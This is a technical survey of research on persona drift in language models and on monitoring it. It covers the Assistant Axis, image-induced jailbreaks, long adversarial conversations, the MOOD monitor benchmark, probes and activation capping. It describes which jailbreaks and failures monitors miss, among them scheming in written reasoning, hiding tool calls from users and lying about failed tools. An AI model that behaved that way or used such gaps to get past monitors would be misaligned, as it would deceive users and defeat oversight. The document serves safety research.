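Lu and colleagues also simulated longer conversations in which nobody assigned the model a role. They wrote five user personas for each of four domains (coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI), and a language model suggested 20 topics for each persona. They ran the experiment separately with each of three models playing the user, so that the habits of one simulated user wouldn't determine the results. The same domains produced the most drift with every combination of target model and simulated user.

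The plotted trajectories are averages over conversations. The average at each turn includes only the conversations that lasted that long, so it can change when some conversations end, even if no conversation moves. Comparing the same conversations at the beginning and end would avoid this.

Lu and colleagues then grouped the users' messages by meaning. Well-defined tasks, requests for edits, technical questions, and how-to questions kept the model near the Assistant end. Messages led to low projections when they pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked what its experiences feel like, shared emotional distress, or asked for text in a particular author's voice. Requests for an author's voice come up in writing help, a domain that stayed in the Assistant range on average, so a domain average can hide individual turns with a low projection.

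The evidence linking drift to harm is indirect, because the simulated conversations show which topics move the activations, while the harm rates come from the two-turn experiment with assigned roles. A low projection during a conversation about grief may not carry the same risk as an equally low projection during a role-play as a demon.

### Accumulated movement or the current topic

To find out what determines a reply's position, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning. They ran a linear regression on these embeddings and found that the latest message predicts the next reply's position well (53% to 77% of the variance) but hardly predicts the change since the previous reply (10%).

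These results may look contradictory, but a model with no memory of earlier turns could produce both. Suppose that the position at turn $t$ depends only on the latest message $m_t$ and some noise:

$$p_t = f(m_t) + e_t.$$

The change since the previous turn is then

$$p_t - p_{t-1} = f(m_t) - f(m_{t-1}) + e_t - e_{t-1}.$$

The latest message determines only the first term. Suppose that message accounts for 65% of the variance in position, and that the values of $f$ for neighboring messages have a correlation of 0.55 because conversations tend to stay on topic. The latest message would then account for about 10% of the variance in the change, as Lu and colleagues found.

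In a model of accumulated drift, each message would instead push the activations further from wherever they already were:

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + g(m_t) + e_t.$$

Under this model, the latest message should predict the change well unless the noise is large, so the measured 10% of variance explained is evidence against it. Even that 10% may be an overestimate, because the embeddings have 1,024 dimensions. An ordinary regression with that many inputs would explain about 7% of the variance in pure noise if it were scored on the same 15,000 messages used to fit it. Lu and colleagues used ridge regression, which reduces this problem.

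The high figure for position also calls for caution, because the regression pools all four domains and some of its success may come from telling therapy messages apart from coding messages. Running the regression separately for each domain would show how much the wording of a message matters once the topic is fixed.

The score seems to reflect mainly what the user is asking for at the moment. While Qwen played a criminal character, its projection fell when the user asked about the character's background and recovered when the user asked for explanations. A drop that had accumulated over many turns should not reverse so easily. But the user's current message may itself depend on earlier turns. For example, someone who writes that they will never talk to anyone else again may be responding to twelve turns of encouragement from the model.

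Some behavioral evidence does suggest that conversation history has an effect. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned persona within eight rounds of conversation with itself. They attributed such drift to the model paying less attention to its system prompt as the conversation grew. That can't explain the drift in Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, because their target models had no system prompt.

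*ContextEcho* found that models' writing changed during long coding sessions. In Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, which lasted at most 15 turns, the models stayed in the Assistant range. The longer sessions might explain the difference, or the models' writing might change without much movement along the axis. In *ContextEcho*, compacting the context did not reliably undo the change, but inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner. This recovery again suggests that recent text has a strong influence.

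### The same request with and without an image

Models that accept images allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can give them the same request with and without an image and use the text-only activation as the reference point for that request.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave three open models 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless image that the models didn't need in order to answer. They also tried replacing the image with a blank one, adding noise to it, replacing it with a written caption, and leaving it out. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

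| Input | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with original image | 61.5 | 31.8 | 57.1 |
| Request with blank image | 56.9 | 38.5 | 52.4 |
| Request with noisy image | 57.2 | 32.9 | 55.3 |
| Request with caption | 5.5 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Request alone | 1.9 | 0.7 | 4.1 |

Adding a caption raised the unsafe rate by less than 4 percentage points, but adding a blank image raised it by 38 to 55. The image's content therefore can't be the main reason for the increase. Inputs with images also formed groups separate from those without on a two-dimensional map of the activations at the last input token.

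The movement and the unsafe answers appear together, but any other difference between inputs with and without an image, such as length, would correlate with the unsafe answers equally well. LLaVA 1.5 represents an image with 576 tokens, while a short caption may need only a dozen or so. Adding 576 tokens of meaningless text to a request without an image would help separate the effect of the image from the effect of length.

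Other datasets move part of the harmful request from the text into the image, so a model might fail to refuse because it doesn't understand the request. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in 972 pairs of text-only and image-and-text requests. Two language models each judged that the two requests had the same intent in at least 97% of the pairs. The refusal rate for harmful requests still fell by about 32 percentage points on average across four open models when the request included an image. When the models didn't refuse, 83% to 98% of their answers at least partly addressed the harmful request, so misunderstanding explains few of the failures.

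### The size and direction of the image shift

Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals fail because the shift moves harmful requests across a refusal boundary, not because of a general drift in meaning. In their measurements, harmful text requests were on the refusal side of this boundary, while most of the image versions were on the other side.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, separate the part of the shift related to jailbreaks from the rest. Their direction $d$ is the difference of means between harmful requests that the model answered and those it refused, scaled to length 1. For each request, they project the shift caused by the image onto it:

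$$s = d^\top (h_{\text{image+text}} - h_{\text{text}}).$$

Both activations come from the last input token, before the answer begins. Dividing $s$ by the length of the whole shift gives the cosine between the shift and the jailbreak direction. This cosine was usually above 0.3 for successful jailbreaks and below 0.1 for harmless requests. Refused requests also had lower cosines than jailbreaks. At a cosine of 0.3, 9% of the shift's squared length lies along the jailbreak direction. Most of the other 91% may reflect ordinary information about the picture, which would dominate a measure of the shift's total length.

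Successful jailbreaks necessarily score higher on average than refusals in the examples used to compute the direction, so that result alone is weak evidence that drift is related to unsafe behavior. A direction computed from one dataset also separated jailbreaks from refusals in other datasets, which is stronger evidence.

Wei, Li and colleagues also varied the images while keeping the text fixed. They added different amounts of noise to images related to harmful requests. The clearer the image, the larger the shift along the jailbreak direction and the more often the jailbreak succeeded. In another test, they ranked five images for each request by how closely they matched the text, so each rank contained the same requests. Closer matches again produced larger shifts and more jailbreaks.

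Noise made little difference in Liu, Shang and colleagues' experiment, but their images were harmless, so the noise had no harmful content to hide. Together, the studies suggest that simply including an image weakens refusals and that a relevant harmful image weakens them further.

This graded relationship is stronger evidence than a comparison of two groups. But a clear picture of a weapon could still shift the activations and separately make a harmful answer more likely. Ruling that out requires removing the shift while keeping the picture.

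### Correlations across models, prompts and turns

In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measured how far image-token activations lay from text-token activations within each of the models they compared, using a distance based on the means and covariances of the two groups. Models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71. When they measured the gap earlier in training, before the models learned to follow instructions about images, the correlation was 0.78.

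The analysis covers only five models. With five independent points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.46 to 0.98. The models also differ in their training data and components, either of which could affect both the gap and safety. Even a reliable correlation across models would not show that any one model becomes less safe when its activations move. A model with a large gap might be less safe on every prompt, including prompts that hardly move its activations.

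Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, instead kept the model fixed and changed its system prompt. They tested five prompts describing personality traits, plus a default condition, on the same 50 harmful requests, already disguised by the same jailbreak method. In Llama 2 13B, the attack succeeded on 14% of requests by default, 38% with a prompt describing an open, imaginative person, and 6% with one describing an agreeable person.

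They trained a probe on the last input token to predict whether each attack would succeed, then averaged its projections for each system prompt. These averages correlated at 0.94 with the success rates. Averaging explains much of the difference between this figure and Lu and colleagues' 0.39 to 0.52. If successful attacks always projected to 1 and failed ones to 0, a system prompt with a 38% success rate would have an average projection of 0.38, and the correlation across system prompts would be perfect. Any probe that predicts individual outcomes well will produce a high correlation between averages, so the 0.94 adds little new evidence.

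The accuracy of the individual predictions may also be overstated. Each request appears six times in the data, once for each condition. Unless all six copies are in the same cross-validation fold, the probe can learn from the training copies which requests usually succeed and use that to predict the test copies.

A fairer test used 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as one for an English tutor, and that were not in the probe's training data. The correlation between average projection and success rate fell to 0.61, which accounts for 37% of the variance. This is decent evidence that the probe's direction is informative beyond the original prompts, but Park and colleagues make no causal claim about it.

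Correlations within one conversation can also mislead, because any two quantities that change steadily over time will be strongly correlated, even if they are unrelated. In Lu and colleagues' conversation between Llama and the distressed user, the projection falls as the replies get worse. But a score that falls by one point per turn has a correlation of −1 with the turn number, and would correlate almost as strongly with the total number of words so far. Researchers would need to check, across many conversations, whether an unusually low projection at one turn predicts a harmful reply at the next, after allowing for the overall trend.

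### Confounders and the designs that remove them

A confounder affects both the activations and the behavior, so it can make them correlate without either causing the other. The table lists three confounders, along with the related problem of measuring the unsafe answer itself.

| Alternative explanation | Design that removes it | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Some topics both move activations and invite unsafe answers | Put the same final request after histories on different topics | The same 440 requests after every first turn (Lu and colleagues) |
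| Longer contexts both move activations and weaken refusals | Compare with a neutral history of the same length | Role prompts of similar length (Park and colleagues) |
| A role's instructions both move activations and call for harm | Compare different turns within one role | Ten questions per role (Lu and colleagues) |
| The words of an unsafe answer move the activations | Take the reading before the answer begins | Last input token (Wei, Li and colleagues) |

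The two-turn experiment avoids most of these problems because it uses the same harmful requests throughout, always at the second turn, and measures drift before the harmful answer. The main remaining problem is role content, which the within-role comparison would address.

In Park and colleagues' results, a role's apparent character poorly predicts its effect. In Llama 2 7B, a system prompt describing a conscientious, cautious person raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. Across the 15 role prompts shared by the 7B and 13B models, the two models' success rates are almost uncorrelated, at about −0.1. The "data analyst" prompt, for example, led to a success rate of 74% in the 7B model and 12% in the 13B model. A human rating of how dangerous each role sounds would therefore not be enough to control for role content.

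They also had a language model rewrite each personality prompt in ten ways. The five traits kept the same ranking by average success rate, so the effect doesn't depend on exact wording. If the projection still predicts success among the ten versions of the same personality, the meaning of the role can't easily explain the correlation.

Liu and colleagues found with *TrajGuard* that jailbreaks often still resemble harmless requests before the model starts answering, so reading the activations at that point can miss them.

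### Falling safety in long adversarial conversations

A conversation's length is especially hard to separate from everything else that happens in it. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate classifier labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

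At first, 85% to 100% of the replies were safe. By the sixth reply, the share had fallen to between 38% and 61%, and by the 51st it was between 15% and 44%. The share fell for all three models and both requests.

Over time, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the model's replies continued to get worse. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier requests and concessions, which remain in the context, may make later compliance more likely. But a message such as "Can you go into more detail?" can look safe by itself and be dangerous after instructions for a weapon, so the classifier's ratings don't establish that the pressure on the model had eased.

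Salmani and Lewis say that their experiment can't identify length as the cause. As a conversation continues, the number of turns, the repeated requests, the user's added context and the model's own earlier answers increase together. They measured behavior, not activations.

Some evidence suggests that multi-turn attacks often don't need the full conversation history. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) found in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* that these attacks could, on average, achieve the same result with about half of their earlier messages removed.

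To separate the possible causes, researchers would need to change one part of the conversation history at a time. They could replace the model's earlier concessions with refusals, or replace the repeated requests with the same number of harmless messages, and then give the model the same final request. If they also recorded the activations at the last template token, they could check whether the same changes restore refusals and reduce drift.

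## Detection tests of distributional distance and learned directions

A company that monitors a model has to decide what to do about each conversation. A detection test measures how well a score supports that decision, whereas a correlation describes a whole set of conversations. The researcher sets a threshold that only a small share of safe conversations exceed. This share, often 1%, is the false-positive rate. The recall is the share of unsafe conversations that exceed the same threshold.

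A score can separate two groups fairly well and still have low recall when few false positives are allowed. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe conversations are Gaussian with equal spread, and the unsafe mean is two standard deviations higher. The AUROC is 0.92, but the threshold that flags 1% of safe conversations is 2.33 standard deviations above the safe mean, and only 37% of unsafe conversations exceed it.

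### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark around monitors they trained themselves. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public safety dataset, and had a language model write replies with different levels of harmful intent. A second model judged how harmful each reply was. They then trained guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify a conversation as safe or unsafe, and tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of the training data.

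To check for leakage, Feng and colleagues had a judge model look for matches to a description of each failure in samples of the training and test data. For six of the failures, the judge found matches in at most 2.9% of the guard model's training sample and at least 98% of the test sample. For "controlling" replies, which push users toward choices that harm them, the figures were 7.8% and 92.8%. They attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge. But the guard model catches controlling replies far more often than any other held-out failure, possibly because it saw some in training.

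They tested four kinds of detector for unfamiliar conversations:

- An ensemble of five guard models, using the highest of their five scores.
- Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model fine-tuned on the safe conversations predicts the text.
- Mahalanobis distance from the activations of the safe training conversations.
- An instruction-tuned model that states how certain it is about whether the assistant behaved well.

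The Mahalanobis detector uses the last token's activations at the guard model's final hidden layer. The guard model processes the finished conversation, so a large distance doesn't show that the assistant's own activations moved while it was writing.

Feng and colleagues add each detector's score to the score of the guard, a safety classifier. They give the detector's score the largest weight that doesn't lower recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They never test distance without the guard, so their results measure what distance adds to it.

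### How much distance adds

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, with a false-positive rate of 1% on familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard alone | Guard + distance | Guard + distance + perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding tool calls from the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
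| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming in written reasoning | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Adding distance and perplexity to the guard raises average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% in the main results, though the abstract gives 39% to 45%. These averages cover eight test sets, including one of familiar unsafe conversations, of which the guard catches about 91% with or without these additions. On the other seven, which test unfamiliar failures, average recall rises from 31% to 39%.

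Jailbreaks account for much of the gain. Three of the failures remain almost undetected, even though conversations with insecure code or lies about tools were among the farthest from the usual line between safe and unsafe activations. Distance improves recall on these three failures by a large factor, but from nearly zero. Perplexity has trouble with lies about tools because only a few words in such a conversation are surprising, and averaging over all its tokens hides them.

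The gain also depends on how many false alarms the company accepts. In Feng and colleagues' tests, adding distance raised average recall by only 1.2 percentage points at a 0.5% false positive rate, but by 12.2 points at 2%. A service that can review very few conversations would therefore benefit least.

Recall also depends on which activations are used. The guard's activations at the last token gave an average recall of 44.8%. Averaging over its tokens, taking the maximum of each coordinate, or using the pretrained model's activations gave between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely better than the guard alone. The last token probably works best because the guard learns to make its decision there. But Feng and colleagues compared these options on the same failures they use for their main results, so the best option's advantage might be smaller on new failures.

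The paper also reports that a small monitor with these detectors can match a guard model 20 times larger. With Qwen2.5, the 1.5-billion-weight guard combined with distance and perplexity reaches 36.7% recall, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-weight guard alone. The result doesn't carry over to Gemma 2, where the combined 2B monitor reaches 34.8% and the 27B guard alone reaches 40.4%. Adding distance also improves the largest Qwen guard, raising its recall to 43.6%.

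### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Treating unfamiliar text as suspicious can cause many false positives. Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, and the guard alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-positive rate to 10.9%, adding distance raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 97.8%. The monitor with distance flagged these conversations at a higher rate than it flagged successful jailbreaks in English.

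A 1% false-positive rate on familiar conversations is a poor guide to how many false alarms a service will see when its users bring unfamiliar ones. Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are failures divided evenly among MOOD's seven types. Adding distance to the guard would catch about 68 more failures. If another 20,000 conversations were harmless but in a language missing from the reference set, adding distance would also produce about 19,700 more false alarms, or almost 300 for each extra failure caught.

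Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference set cut the false-positive rate to 7.6%, with average recall still at 44.8%. It may seem odd that so few examples could matter among tens of thousands. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 conversations with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and Swahili moves activations 100 units that way. This adds 10,000 to the squared distance. Including 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance in that direction to about

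$$1 + \frac{20 \times 100^2}{40{,}000} = 6,$$

so the same movement now adds only about 1,700.

The larger variance also makes the detector less sensitive to harmful conversations that move in the same direction. MOOD has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so the experiment can't show whether the repaired monitor would catch them. The guard scored perfectly on the harmless Swahili conversations, but a guard that called everything in Swahili safe would get the same score.

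*Trust The Typical* (2026) takes a more optimistic view. It treats safety as typicality and argues that jailbreaks are out of distribution by definition, because they must deviate from natural language. But the ordinary questions in a Crescendo attack need not contain any unnatural language. And even if every jailbreak were out of distribution, the Swahili result shows that not every out-of-distribution input is a jailbreak.

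Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, also model only safe activations, because classifiers trained on known harms miss new ones. Their detector uses only the small group of sparse-autoencoder features that nearby activations share, which avoids modeling thousands of coordinates at once. It performs close to optimally when calibrated with 1% of out-of-distribution data, but a developer would have no examples of an unforeseen failure to calibrate with.

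### Learned directions on unfamiliar data

A probe learns whatever separates its labeled examples, which may have little to do with safety. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested for this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, covering jailbreaks, direct harmful requests, harmless chat, and instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Fomin trained probes on the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B. The AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test data both included examples from every dataset, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

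Most of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can predict the label by identifying the dataset. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the activations 89% of the time. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, the probe's accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that carry information about safety.

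A method that works well on one model may also fail on another. On InjecAgent, a held-out dataset of malicious instructions in tool results, the probe detected 98.9% of attacks with Llama 3.1 8B and none with Qwen 3.5 2B.

A small change to the prompt can recover part of the lost detection performance. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and reads the activations there. This improved detection on left-out datasets by up to about 4 AUROC points across three model families. The instruction helped even when its class labels were meaningless, but an off-topic instruction did little. So the information a probe needs may be present but poorly concentrated at the usual token.

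The best way to fit a direction varies too. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to compare difference of means with logistic regression, which fits a direction to separate labeled examples. Logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes situations better, but difference of means detected sycophancy better. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this reversal partly to the data.

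### Probes in persona coordinates

If probes fail because they learn features of a dataset, restricting them to directions related to persona might help. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tested this with a method adapted from the Assistant Axis. They had Llama 3.2 3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged each character's activations at layer 14 and ran PCA on the averages, then repeated this with sycophantic and blunt characters. In both cases, the first component separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones, and the default assistant lay near the harmless group.

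They then described each answer in ten other datasets by its position along the first three components and trained probes on those three numbers. For most pairs of different datasets, a probe trained this way on one and tested on the other did better than a probe trained on the raw activations. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, some of the three-number probes did worse than the raw probes, as expected if the raw probes had been using features specific to that dataset.

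The improvement could come from using fewer dimensions rather than from the personas. A probe trained on raw activations can easily overfit, because each activation has 3,072 coordinates and the training sets had between 84 and 599 examples. Mahadik and Skapars therefore included two controls, a random subspace and the main components of the dataset. They plot the results but do not state a margin over either control in the text.

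The random subspace is an easy control to beat, at least in the main experiments, where it has one dimension and so captures very little of the difference between two groups. The components of the dataset are a harder test because they keep the largest variation in the activations. An even better control would use components from characters that differ in something unrelated to honesty, such as profession. If those components helped just as much, the benefit would come from role-playing data in general.

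The test sets are also small, with 22 to 201 examples. At chance level, the AUROC on 40 balanced examples has a standard error of about 0.09, so the pattern across many pairs of datasets is more informative than any one pair. That pattern supports the idea that persona directions transfer across datasets, but it comes from only two small Llama models and two kinds of behavior.

### Distance and a probe on the same data

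Fomin's study comes closest to a direct comparison. Its contrastive method classifies a prompt by its Mahalanobis distances to the malicious and benign averages. On held-out datasets, this method classified 76.0% of prompts correctly, compared with 81.8% for the probe.

That comparison unfairly favors the probe, because Fomin's results for the five benign datasets imply a false-positive rate of 6.8% for the probe and 3.1% for distance. Fomin also reports the probe's results at a stricter threshold, with 3.0% false positives, which allows a fairer comparison. The figures for distance are weighted averages of the results for individual datasets.

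| Attack | Distance | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 70% | 64% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 84% | 54% |
| Malicious instructions in tool results | 100% | 88% |
| Malicious instructions in emails and other text | About 33% | 60% |

At similar false-positive rates, distance detects more attacks than the probe for three of the four kinds. The probe's higher overall accuracy comes largely from the remaining kind, which makes up almost half of the malicious prompts. Fomin suggests that detecting an instruction embedded in other text requires a learned boundary. Most of such a prompt can be an ordinary email, which may keep the activation close to the benign average.

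This method still uses labeled attacks, so it doesn't measure unfamiliarity in the way MOOD's detector does. None of these studies compares a probe with a distance computed only from safe examples, using the same conversations for both. They also don't compare the Assistant Axis with such a distance in conversations that gradually become unsafe, which would be the most useful test for drift.

### Probes and text classifiers

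Guan and colleagues compared activation probes with text classifiers more directly, using the same Qwen2.5 32B answers on which they compared pooling rules. On complete answers, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.996 for Qwen3Guard, a classifier that reads only the text, and 0.995 for a language model they fine-tuned for the task.

The gap is larger in practice than one would expect from these numbers. Guan and colleagues set each threshold on a separate group of safe answers, aiming for 1% false positives. In the test data, the probe with a rolling mean and the fine-tuned text classifier both caught 92.8% of harmful answers, but the probe flagged 6.8% of safe answers, compared with 0.2% for the text classifier. A threshold can therefore produce far more false positives than intended, even when nobody has deliberately changed the subject or language.

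The probe does better while the model is still writing. Qwen3Guard caught slightly more harmful answers than the rolling-mean probe and caught them sooner, typically 3% of the way through. But it also raised false alarms on 5.8% of safe answers, compared with 1.7% for the probe, and needed about 760,000 times as much additional computation, because the probe reuses activations the model has already computed.

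Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how probes handle a shift from short to long prompts, which matters for long conversations. They trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in short prompts, then hid similar requests among code in prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. One that used only the highest scores missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Their preferred design, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighboring tokens, missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

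That probe was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to classify the same requests. The probe's weighted error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When another model disguised the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues got the lowest error by having the probe decide clear cases and pass the rest, about 8% of requests, to Flash.

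Text classifiers don't always generalize better than probes. In Fomin's data, Llama Guard caught 97% of direct harmful requests at a 3% false-positive rate, while the probe caught 64%. For malicious instructions in emails and other text, the probe caught 60% and Llama Guard caught 27%. But at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, another text classifier, Prompt Guard 2, caught 37% of those same attacks, while the probe caught 21%. The probe wasn't trained on the dataset it was tested on, but the text classifiers' developers may have used some of these public datasets.

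### Known and unforeseen failures

A learned direction should detect failures better than distance when developers have examples of a failure and its direction stays stable across topics, languages and conversation lengths. It can ignore harmless variation, and its sign distinguishes movement toward the failure from movement away from it. Distance should work better when a failure is new and the activations move into a region that safe conversations rarely reach. Distance also requires the service's ordinary traffic to resemble the reference set, or false alarms will overwhelm the reviewers.

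MOOD offers some evidence that training a guard on some failures helps it detect others. Feng and colleagues retrained their Gemma 2 9B guard with six of the seven failures added to its training data and tested it on the seventh. Recall on scheming was 82% for the retrained guard and 48% for the original guard with distance. For lies about missing tools, the figures were 31% and 3%. Across all seven failures, average recall was 52% for the retrained guards and 39% for the original guard with distance and perplexity.

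The retrained guards had an advantage because some of the failures resemble each other. For example, adding only the conversations with hidden tool calls to the training data raised recall on lies about missing tools from 0.6% to 28%. None of the other failures closely resembled insecure code. A guard retrained on the other six failures caught 1.9% of it, and the original guard with distance added caught 1.8%. For jailbreaks, adding distance did slightly better than the extra training, at 65% compared with 61%.

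Labeled examples of related failures therefore seem more valuable than distance when developers can get them. Distance is a reasonable addition for failures nobody has thought to label, but insecure code shows that it can almost entirely miss a failure that is new to the monitor. Crescendo attacks may be hard for both methods to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that these attacks resemble harmless examples, which would lower a probe's score and could also bring the activations closer to a safe reference set.

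## Interventions that test whether drift causes unsafe behavior

A drift score can predict unsafe behavior even if the drift doesn't cause it, so researchers also have to change the activations and see what the model does.

### Restoring and inducing drift

Under the drift hypothesis, the context moves the activations, and this movement makes unsafe answers more likely. But the context can also affect the answer in other ways. For example, the model may follow the instructions in a jailbreak prompt wherever its activations fall on the measured axis.

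A restoration test keeps the harmful context but sets the drifted component back to its value without that context. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $p_0$ is the undrifted projection, the new activation is

$$h' = h + (p_0 - v^\top h)\,v.$$

If unsafe answers depend on the drift, removing it should make them rarer. In an induction test, the researcher gives the model a neutral context, sets the activation component that drifted to its drifted value, and checks whether unsafe answers become more common. Both tests must end with the same harmful request, because without one the model has nothing harmful to comply with.

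Almost any change to the activations might alter behavior, so both tests also need a control that moves the activation along random directions, each time by the same distance that the real test moved it along $v$. Resetting the component along a random direction to its undrifted value would change almost nothing, because in 4,096 dimensions only about 1/64 of the drift's length typically lies along a random direction.

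Moving activations the same distance in different directions can disturb a model by different amounts. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions when their side effects are equal. They measure the side effect as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities after neutral sentences.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Condition (invented) | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Neutral context | 4% |
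| Harmful context | 40% |
| Harmful context, component restored | 13% |
| Harmful context, random push of equal size | 38% |
| Neutral context, drift induced | 16% |
| Neutral context, random push of equal size | 5% |

The harmful context adds 36 percentage points, and restoring the component removes 27 of them, so 75% of the increase depends on that component. The random push removes only 2 points, so general disturbance explains little of that reduction. If the random push had lowered the rate to 20%, general disturbance might have explained most of the 27 points. With 200 conversations per condition, the margin of error on the 27 points would be about 8 points.

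Inducing the drift adds only 12 points, a third of the full increase. This is compatible with restoration removing 75% of the increase, because drift might have most of its effect in combination with something else in the context, such as an instruction to play a criminal. The 9 points that remain after restoration could come from effects of the text other than drift, or from drift in directions that the researcher didn't restore.

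### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues steered models by adding a multiple of the Assistant Axis to the activations at a middle layer, at every token. To check first whether this changed the persona, they chose 50 roles, such as debugger and lawyer, that a model usually plays while still calling itself an AI. When they steered away from the Assistant, the models more often took on the role completely. For example, when Qwen was playing a debugger and was asked for its name, it normally gave its own. With steering, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience, and with stronger steering, it prayed to a god of code.

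The safety test used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that assigns the model a persona. Without steering, 65.3% to 88.5% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models got only the harmful question. Steering toward the Assistant significantly reduced harmful answers, mostly because the models offered something harmless instead. For example, when a user asked Llama, playing an eco-extremist, how to disrupt businesses, the steered model suggested boycotts instead of vandalism and cyberattacks. Steering away from the Assistant raised the success rate only slightly.

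Steering toward the Assistant resembles a restoration test, but it adds a fixed amount and so can move an activation past its undrifted value. Steering away is a weak induction test because the jailbreak is still in the prompt and most attacks already succeed. It would be better to steer away on the plain harmful questions, where the rate of harmful answers could rise much further. The main results also lack a comparison with random directions. The different effects of steering toward and away partly make up for this, since steering that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to make its answers safer in one direction and slightly less safe in the other.

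### Activation capping

Capping is closer to a true restoration test because it changes an activation only when its projection is below a floor $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0).$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. Suppose $v = (1, 0)$, $\tau = 5$ and $h = (3, 4)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is 3, so the minimum is $3 - 5 = -2$, and the activation becomes $(5, 4)$. An activation of $(7, 4)$ is already above the floor, so it does not change.

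Lu and colleagues found they had to cap several neighboring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, with a floor near the average default reply. This cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%. If jailbreaks had raised a model's harmful rate from 2% to 80%, for example, a 60% cut would bring it to 32%. Capping would then have removed 48 of the 78 added points, and the capped component would not explain the other 30.

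The capped models were also tested on 541 instruction-following problems, 1,400 general knowledge questions, 1,000 math problems and 171 tests of emotional intelligence. Overall performance did not fall, and some settings slightly improved it. This is good evidence that capping doesn't cause general damage, since a model with badly disrupted activations would probably get worse at math. But these benchmarks don't measure whether a capped model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, or whether it can still write a convincing villain in a novel. If capping pushes a model too far toward the Assistant, these problems might appear first.

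### Restoration or an added safety push

A strict restoration test would restore the projection that the same question produces without the jailbreak. Lu and colleagues instead use one floor for every question, which may push activations further toward the Assistant than restoration would. The floor appears to come from scores for whole replies, but capping applies it to each token, and token scores vary around the reply's average. If token scores are Gaussian with mean at the floor and standard deviation $\sigma$, raising the lower ones to the floor increases the average by about $0.4\sigma$. Capping would then make an ordinary reply more Assistant-like than it would otherwise be, and it is applied at 8 or 16 consecutive layers.

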